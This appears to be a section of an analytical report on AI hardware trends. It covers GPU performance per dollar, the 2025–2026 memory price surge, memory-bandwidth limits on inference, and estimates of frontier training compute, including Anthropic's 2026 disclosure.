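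Epoch's longer comparison spans several generations, from the P100, launched in 2016, to the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, but it has about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is a little over five doublings in nine years, or one about every 1.7 years.

This example probably makes the GB300 look better than it is. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the closely related B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, whereas the usual ratio is 2. Multiplying by number length therefore doesn't fully cancel the benefit of the shorter format. If Epoch used the 4-bit speed, scoring the chip on 8-bit numbers would reduce 37 to about 24, and the doubling time would be close to two years.

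All these series use peak speeds from specification sheets. Nvidia's peak figures assume a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly, and real programs often wait for data from memory or other chips. Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

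The price data are weaker. Nvidia publishes no list price for its top chips, so both research groups rely on reported deals and estimates, and Epoch uses a single price for most chips for as long as they are sold. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit an outside buyer would pay. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300 in Epoch's data. Google's and Amazon's chips made up little of the spending, so they have little effect on the trend. Epoch's prices also exclude the rest of the data centre, and the series stops at the end of 2025, just before a generation of chips for which that omission matters a lot.

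### Nvidia's Rubin generation

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, is now in full production. Hashrate Index lists its peak 4-bit speed as 35 petaFLOP/s (35 million billion operations per second) for training and 50 for inference, compared with 10 for the first Blackwell chips. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, is a fairer comparison. It reaches 14 petaFLOP/s, and Rubin's training speed is 2.5 times that.

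Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies will pay $55,000 for each Rubin GPU. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports that this is 57% more than the price of the previous generation. At that price, Rubin's peak speed per dollar of GPU is about 1.6 times the previous generation's. The two generations went on sale a little over a year apart, so the gain roughly matches Epoch's trend of 49% a year.

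Performance per dollar improves less for complete systems than for individual chips. The same bank estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the GB300 version, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory makes up about a quarter of the new price. At these prices, training speed per dollar rises by a factor of only about 1.3, and inference speed per dollar by a factor of about 1.8. Quotes vary, and Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports prices of up to $8.8 million.

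Nvidia claims much larger gains for Rubin, saying that it needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell for training and produces text at a tenth of the cost. Ibarra and colleagues checked the inference claims against measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack. Nvidia's largest gains came from comparing Rubin with a Blackwell system running 2025 software. When the same Blackwell system ran July 2026 software, Rubin produced text at about two-thirds of Blackwell's cost at ordinary speeds, and at about a third of the cost when each user gets 200 to 250 tokens (word fragments) per second.

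Rubin's software was still immature in July, so these figures may improve. They include Rubin's higher ownership cost, which Ibarra and colleagues put at $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $1.84 for the older Blackwell system. A gain of 1.5 to 3 times is far less than 10 times, but substantial for one generation.

### Whether chip gains are running out

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI argued that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. Dettmers is an expert on short number formats, so the argument carries some weight. Dettmers wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that designers had since relied on features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips beside the processor), a unit for moving data, and finally 8-bit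 and 4-bit numbers.

The physical argument for this is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but moving data across a chip doesn't become more efficient at the same rate. Designers could easily add arithmetic circuits, but memory couldn't supply them with data. Dettmers also expected improvements to whole racks to run out by 2026 or 2027. He argued that linear gains in AI need exponentially more computation, and that better GPUs used to offset that growth. Without further GPU improvements, he expected scaling to become physically infeasible within one or two years.

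The claim about 2018 is wrong if taken literally. Epoch's series shows performance per dollar rising 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, on a measure that mostly excludes shorter number formats. The claim's dates are also inaccurate, since Nvidia introduced 16-bit circuits and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017.

The point about one-off features is much stronger, and both Dally's breakdown and Rubin's new 3-bit format support it. Rubin stores each number as a 3-bit code and looks it up in a table of eight values, but then multiplies using 8-bit numbers. This saves memory without making the arithmetic any faster than ordinary 8-bit work. Dettmers had predicted that any format below 4 bits would involve this kind of tradeoff.

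Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the speed they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu also saw room for training with 4-bit numbers, and pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware.

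Dally's slides show that better software made Nvidia's A100 chip up to 2.5 times faster on standard training tests in two and a half years. But software gains are also limited. Raising a program from 20% of the chip's peak speed to 100%, which no real program reaches, would make it five times faster, equal to about four years of growth at Epoch's rate.

The two also debated in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, where Dettmers again stressed the bottleneck in moving data and Fu stressed the unused capacity. Their positions conflict less than the titles of their essays suggest. Chips often sit idle during inference because they are waiting for memory, so the bottleneck Dettmers describes causes part of the unused capacity Fu describes. Software can reduce the waiting, but some of the improvement has to come from faster memory.

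Rubin is the first real test of Dettmers's prediction, and its measured gains are evidence against that prediction. Growth could still slow later, because it depends on designers finding new features as the old ones run out. If designers stopped finding new features, smaller transistors would be the main remaining source of gains in Dally's breakdown. With gains of 10% a year and constant chip prices, performance per dollar would double about every seven and a half years.

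## Memory and storage prices

The argument that cheaper computing makes machines smarter depends on cheap memory as well as fast processors. A computer keeps the data it is working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. It keeps files on hard disks or in flash memory, which holds data without power. The prices of all three fell for decades, but the decline had slowed well before prices rose sharply in 2025.

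### The long fall in prices

The research group AI Impacts found in 2020 that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM had fallen tenfold about every five years since 1957. After 2010, the decline slowed to a rate at which the same drop would take about 14 years. One reason is that manufacturers can't keep shrinking the capacitors in DRAM, which have to hold enough charge for the chip to read them reliably.

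Hard disk prices began to fall more slowly at about the same time. The price per byte fell by 30 to 50% a year from the late 1980s to 2010, but by little more than 10% a year for most of the following decade. Flash prices kept falling quickly for longer. A consumer flash drive cost about $1 per gigabyte in 2012 and about 10 cents in 2019. Prices fell more slowly after that, except during a glut in 2023.

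At the post-2010 rate, a dollar bought about 18% more DRAM each year. The speed of AI chips per dollar grew by 33% a year in one of Epoch's two series and 49% in the other. So memory was already getting cheaper much more slowly than computation before the shortage began.

DRAM prices also swing widely around their trend. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the market research firm Counterpoint, which put the previous peak for server memory, in 2018, at about $1 per gigabit (one-eighth of a gigabyte). Prices later fell to 20 to 30 cents per gigabit.

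### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. That increase cancels about ten years of price declines at the post-2010 rate. Flash prices rose even more. Knight reported the increases up to May 2026 in *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%*, citing Bloomberg.

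| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | 5.5× |
| DRAM revenue, all manufacturers | $41.4 billion (Q3 2025) | $192.6 billion (Q3 2026) | 4.7× |
| Flash contract prices | September 2025 | May 2026 | over 7× |
| Flash revenue, all manufacturers | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | about 5× |

The DRAM revenue figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Revenue rose 365% in a year by these figures, and Counterpoint independently found a rise of 369%.

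Several outlets compare that 369% with a rise of only about 4% in bits shipped, but the two numbers probably cover different periods. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) gives the 4% as growth over the previous quarter, while the 369% is growth over a year. Even if shipments had grown by a fifth over the year, the average price would still have nearly quadrupled.

The average flash buyer paid less than the headline sevenfold price rise suggests. Revenue is price times volume, so if revenue rose fivefold and volume didn't shrink, the average price can't have risen sevenfold. Contract quotes cover particular products, and some buyers had locked in lower prices earlier. Flash prices were still rising in the third quarter of 2026, by about 16% per bit, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*.

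### Why prices rose

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI estimates that they used more than 90% of the HBM made in 2025. HBM is made in the same factories as ordinary DRAM, but Micron, one of the three big manufacturers, has said that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much capacity. This is because the individual chips are larger and more of them are wasted when manufacturers stack them. A factory that moves 30% of its capacity to HBM therefore loses 30% of its ordinary output and makes only about a third as many bits of HBM in its place.

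HBM is only one cause of higher memory prices, and during 2026 it may not have been the main one. Its revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from DDR memory rose 500% in a year, so HBM's share of the market shrank. Counterpoint attributes this shift to AI agents, which run programs, search files and browse the web on ordinary servers. IT之家 reports that AI data centres now have two graphics processors per CPU, down from four. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Rubin rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as before.

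Manufacturers couldn't respond quickly because a memory factory takes years to build. Micron's first new plant in Idaho won't produce wafers until mid-2027. In the meantime, AI companies outbid other buyers. Phone shipments fell 20% in a year, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million in the third quarter.

Supply may get worse before it improves. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may mean the supply left for smaller customers, since a cut of that size across the whole market would be hard to miss.

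### A shortage or a higher cost of production

Micron's accounts are good evidence against a rise in the cost of making memory, which would make high prices permanent. In the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, Micron had revenue of $54.23 billion and a gross margin of 86.8%, so production cost it about $7.2 billion. That is well below its revenue of about $11.3 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, before most of the price rise. Micron could have cut its prices by 85% and still covered the cost of making the chips.

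This is a shortage, and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School points out that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. He expects that to happen in late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce's forecast is similar. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and then more and more slowly through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The 2027 forecasts compound to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Digitec's *Trendforce* reports that prices then fall from the first quarter of 2028 in TrendForce's main scenario, or from late 2027 if server makers cut their orders.

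The manufacturers disagree. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Both companies gain leverage in price negotiations when customers believe this, but they may still be right. TrendForce has also changed its own forecast. On November 6 it said that price rises should gain momentum in early 2027, but twelve days later it forecast smaller rises.

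Long-term contracts could also delay a fall in prices. Micron has signed 26 multi-year agreements that require customers to pay whether or not they take the chips. But such contracts also limit increases, and TrendForce says price caps already apply to nearly half of DRAM purchases.

When the shortage ends, competition should push prices back towards production costs. Those costs were falling slowly before 2025, and the shortage does not make them fall faster. The most likely outcome is a large one-time drop in prices, followed by a return to the slow decline of the 2010s.

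### The effect on AI chip prices

Memory's share of AI chip costs was rising even before memory prices jumped. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Spending on HBM grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. HBM prices spiked only in early 2026, so most of this increase probably came from selling more chips with more memory on each. A B200 has 180 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the older H100.

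The price rise is clearer in complete systems. Morgan Stanley's estimated price for a Rubin rack is nearly double its predecessor's, and memory makes up about a quarter of the Rubin price. If that quarter covers all the memory in the rack, memory explains at most half of the increase. The rest comes from the more powerful processors and other parts.

HBM may still get more expensive, because its price lagged behind that of ordinary DRAM in 2026. TrendForce expects the newest type, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, compared with an average of $1.90 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026.

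TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gives a much higher forecast. It puts memory and flash at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows 98% and then 50%. This implies that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9% in 2027, which is hard to believe during a construction boom. The forecast also dates from August, and TrendForce's November price forecasts for 2027 are fairly modest, so 68% is probably too high. Even a smaller share would mean that part of the growth in AI budgets pays for higher memory prices instead of more computing.

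### Why bandwidth can matter more than price

A chip also needs to read its memory quickly. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, therefore limits how fast the model can produce text.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, on a single H100. Each parameter takes one byte, so the model fills 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second:

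time to read = 70 GB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds

The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations. The H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is about 1,979 trillion operations per second:

time to calculate = 140 billion / 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

The chip spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data. Making its calculations ten times as fast would barely help, but doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the overall speed.

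Serving many users at once reduces the waste. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the useful arithmetic grows. Operators therefore get the most out of a GPU by handling many requests together, as Tom's Hardware explains.

| Users served at once | Reading time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
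|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 21 ms | 2.3 ms | 1,500 | 48 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 7.1 ms | 4,800 | 48 |
| 295 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 14,000 | 48 |
| 600 | 21 ms | 42 ms | 14,000 | 24 |

Adding users barely slows text generation until there are about 295 of them. Beyond that, arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the bottleneck, and everyone's text slows down. Training processes huge amounts of text in parallel, so memory bandwidth limits it much less.

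The table is too optimistic because it leaves out the cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Each user needs a separate cache. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.16 megabytes per token with 8-bit numbers. The 10 gigabytes left over on the H100 hold about 61,000 tokens, enough for 61 users with a thousand tokens each. An agent that has read 262,000 tokens of files and web pages needs 43 gigabytes, which doesn't fit.

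The amount of memory therefore also matters, and small increases can have large effects. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. After loading a 70-gigabyte model, the H200 has 71 gigabytes free, about seven times the H100's 10. It also reads data from memory 43% faster.

### How far bandwidth lags behind arithmetic

Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, reports that over two decades peak computing speed grew roughly 60,000-fold and bandwidth 100-fold. These correspond to doubling times of about 1.3 and 3 years.

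Memory capacity has also fallen behind processing speed. Moravec's ratio was one megabyte for each million instructions per second, but an H100 has one megabyte for about 25,000 million operations per second. An operation isn't quite an instruction, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.

According to Wing, speed gains between Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, and Rubin were at least 56-fold for arithmetic with short numbers and 11-fold for bandwidth. Shorter numbers exaggerate that gap, because a chip can read twice as many parameters per second with the same bandwidth when each is stored in half as many bits. If the numbers got shorter by half between the two chips, Rubin reads parameters about 22 times as fast as the A100, and arithmetic speed has grown about 2.5 times as much as reading speed, instead of 5 times. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew 2.4-fold,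 about as much as 8-bit arithmetic speed.

The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has still grown quickly because companies bought so many chips. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equivalent to 21 million H100s, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch multiplied each chip's published bandwidth by estimated shipments. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch had to model the split. Accounting for that and other uncertainties, Epoch estimated growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The estimate counts chips shipped, some of which may be in warehouses, and its growth rate includes the 2023 surge in chip sales.

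AI scaling has continued despite a 2023 prediction that memory would halt it. Buying more chips increases the world's total memory bandwidth, and so the number of users those chips can serve, but it doesn't make each chip read from memory faster. To make a single model answer faster, developers have to split it across several chips that each read a part, which requires fast links between them.

### The Inference Performance Index

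Neither peak arithmetic speed nor bandwidth fully measures a chip's inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which combines them with memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

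In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales and estimated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the details. Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of peak computing speed.

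In Epoch's model, one GB300 does as much agent work as eight H200s. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.7 times that of one H200, so most of the gain must come from its larger memory, shorter number formats and faster links to other chips. The H200's sevenfold gain in spare memory suggests that these improvements reinforce each other when contexts are long.

The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The growth rate still holds if other chips fall short by the same proportion, but Epoch's check doesn't show whether they do. The result also depends on the chosen workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of memory, so the gain would be smaller for a chatbot with short conversations than for an agent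 reading a large code base.

Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold. A GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, but Epoch's model predicts that a Rubin chip will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

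## Counts of the computing power used for AI

The total computing power used for AI has grown much faster than the speed of each chip, because developers have also bought many more chips and run them for longer. Most AI companies don't publish their chip counts or the size of their training runs, so most of the figures below are outsiders' estimates.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

The easiest case is a model whose developer publishes its size and the amount of text it learned from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more:

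training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

When developers keep those numbers secret, estimators multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 95 days at full speed would come to 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 20% utilization, Together AI's figure for leading runs, and 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 40%. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two even when both the number of chips and the training time have leaked.

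For some models, outsiders don't know the hardware either. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several such models from their benchmark scores. This method assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, so it overestimates the compute of any developer with unusually good algorithms. The estimates also can't be used as evidence that more compute makes AI more capable, because the method already assumes it.

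The definition of training compute has become less clear too. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used to make up 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI. Developers now do much more training afterwards, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They also train models on text that other models wrote, and it's debatable whether the computing used to produce that text should count.

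### Growth before and after 2010

Amodei and Hernandez (2018), in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Hernandez and Brown later took their figure of a 300,000-fold rise from this analysis. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 models going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that.

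Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, while doubling every six months means growing fourfold. The slower rate is more believable because it is based on more models over a longer period. It is also consistent with later estimates of four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010.

Growth in the computing power used for AI accelerated around 2010, from about 1.5-fold a year to about fourfold. Faster progress in chips doesn't explain this, because the speed of graphics processors per dollar grew by only about a third each year between 2006 and 2021. Researchers had found that neural networks ran well on these chips and improved with larger training runs, which gave companies a reason to spend more. In contrast, budgets had shrunk between 1960 and 1990, by Moravec's account.

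Growth doesn't seem to have accelerated again. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval, four- to sixfold, includes the earlier rate.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's breakdown of the growth in computing power used for frontier models since 2018. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar breakdown for AI supercomputers.

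| Growth per year | Frontier training runs, since 2018 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Length of training run | 1.5× | does not apply |
| Combined | about 3.6× | about 2.5× |

The combined figure for training runs is lower than Epoch's fivefold growth since 2020, but the two estimates cover different years and may cover different models. Training compute grew faster than the machines partly because runs got longer.

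Pilz and colleagues built their dataset from company announcements, rankings of supercomputers and records of known training runs. They fitted their trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first came into use. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. Summit, a US government machine, led in 2019 and was unusually large for its time. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, led in March 2025 and was a little over 50 times as fast. Growth between those two machines was only about 1.9-fold a year.

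More recent data show faster growth at single sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But these data cover less than two years, and a few very large projects could easily account for most of the growth.

### How much of the growth was bought

The even split between chip count and chip speed overstates technology's contribution, because faster chips also cost more. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year, while performance rose 2.5-fold. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.3 times as much computing speed as a year earlier (2.5 / 1.9), which is close to Epoch's long-run figure for graphics processors.

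Growth factors multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the total growth. Spending accounts for ln 1.9 / ln 2.5, or about 70%, of the growth in supercomputer performance, and price-performance accounts for the remaining 30%.

For training runs, the share of compute growth that comes from spending is less certain. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, which would mean that spending accounts for nearly 80% of the fivefold growth in compute. An older figure in its *Data on AI Models* is 2.4-fold a year, which would lower the share to a little over half. For the older figure, Epoch spreads the cost of a cluster over the time a training run occupies it, so a longer run counts as more spending. On either figure, spending contributed more than better chips did.

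This is a problem for the original argument, in which cheaper computation drives progress. At 1.3-fold a year, cheaper hardware alone would have made supercomputers about five times as fast over six years, whereas the measured trend compounds to about 240-fold.

### Chip sales and world capacity

Sales records give a broader count than lists of supercomputers. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from financial reports, company disclosures and press reports. Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

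By the end of 2025, these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were in use, because chips take time to install: about 16 million if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The sales total is also approximate, because companies' financial quarters end on different dates and Epoch AI had to extrapolate some of the sales for the last quarter of 2025.

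Epoch AI's *AI data centers* provides a partial check on these sales estimates. It uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The counts also roughly agree about location. Pilz and colleagues placed about 75% of the capacity in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's separate data on chip imports give 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

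In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold. In October, Epoch reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

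The January figure combined the surge that followed ChatGPT's release with the slower growth afterwards, so growth didn't suddenly slow between January and October. Epoch had fitted the January trend to quarterly sales as well, as shown by a passage Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

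### Why total capacity can grow faster than sales

Total capacity is the sum of all past sales minus retired chips, so it can grow at a different rate from sales. The table below uses Epoch's growth rates, but the starting amount is made up and no chips are retired.

| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
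| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

Sales growth drops to 2.5-fold in 2024, while growth in the total takes several years to fall to that rate. The real figures look similar. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over the year to mid-2026 also fits this pattern.

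The total is therefore a poor early warning of a slowdown. If it triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new. Even if sales then stopped growing, the total would still rise by 67% the next year and 40% the year after.

It's unclear whether sales growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence that it has, but the change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. There is also some evidence against a slowdown. The total computing capacity of Google chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though this covers only one supplier and one quarter.

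Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about what recent spending would buy. The big cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch recently estimated that performance per dollar is rising 49% a year. Together these give 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5. Sales of computing capacity are still growing exponentially and very fast, but the growth rate has not risen since 2023.

### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

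In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders rarely get such a chance to check their estimates. Some of the models trained with under 10²⁶ operations set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes the training after pretraining.

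Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", far below the rumored billions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* reports that Anthropic also said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model.

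A reply to backslashN shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 120 training tokens for each. After Kaplan's post, Nesov suggested that 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each might be closer. Since this method ties the number of tokens to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size:

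6 × 60 × (450 billion)² ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable, but the second gives about a quarter of the compute.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the released models, not all, so some runs may have been larger. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶. Other companies have certainly exceeded that. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

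Even so, most Claude models are far below the usual trend line of fivefold growth a year. Starting from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in early 2023, that trend reaches nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used under five times as much compute as GPT-4 and less than 1/35 of the mid-2026 trend value. OpenAI's models have also departed from the trend. Transformer, citing Epoch, reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

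Errors in the estimates distort the measured growth rate only if they have changed over time. If every estimate were four times too high, the growth rate would be the same. But developers disclosed more about older models, so the errors are probably larger for recent ones. If the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2026 were four times too high, true growth would have been 5 / 4^(1/6), or about fourfold a year instead of fivefold. The long-run trend would still be rapid growth, but estimates of the trend since early 2025 are much less reliable because closed developers have disclosed so little about their recent models.

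More importantly, the largest training runs no longer reliably produce the most capable models. A trend line through the largest runs still shows what companies can build, but it is a worse guide to the compute used for the best models, some of which get more of their capability from better algorithms.

Anthropic could have done much larger training runs. It probably had access to over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a million H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use. That is nearly five times the estimate for the first half of 2025. Much of that money probably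 paid for experiments and unreleased models, so research computing can grow quickly while the final training runs stay fairly small.

### Current spending

Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. According to Live Trading News' *AI Development* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimated about the same total in August, with nearly $800 billion of it from US cloud companies.

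Published shares of US gross domestic product (GDP) range from 0.8% to 3%, mostly because they count different things.

| Spending counted | Size relative to US GDP |
|---|---|
| All AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | 3% |
| Capital spending by five large US cloud companies, first quarter of 2026 | about 2% |
| All computing infrastructure built in the US, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| The AI part of that infrastructure | about 0.8% |

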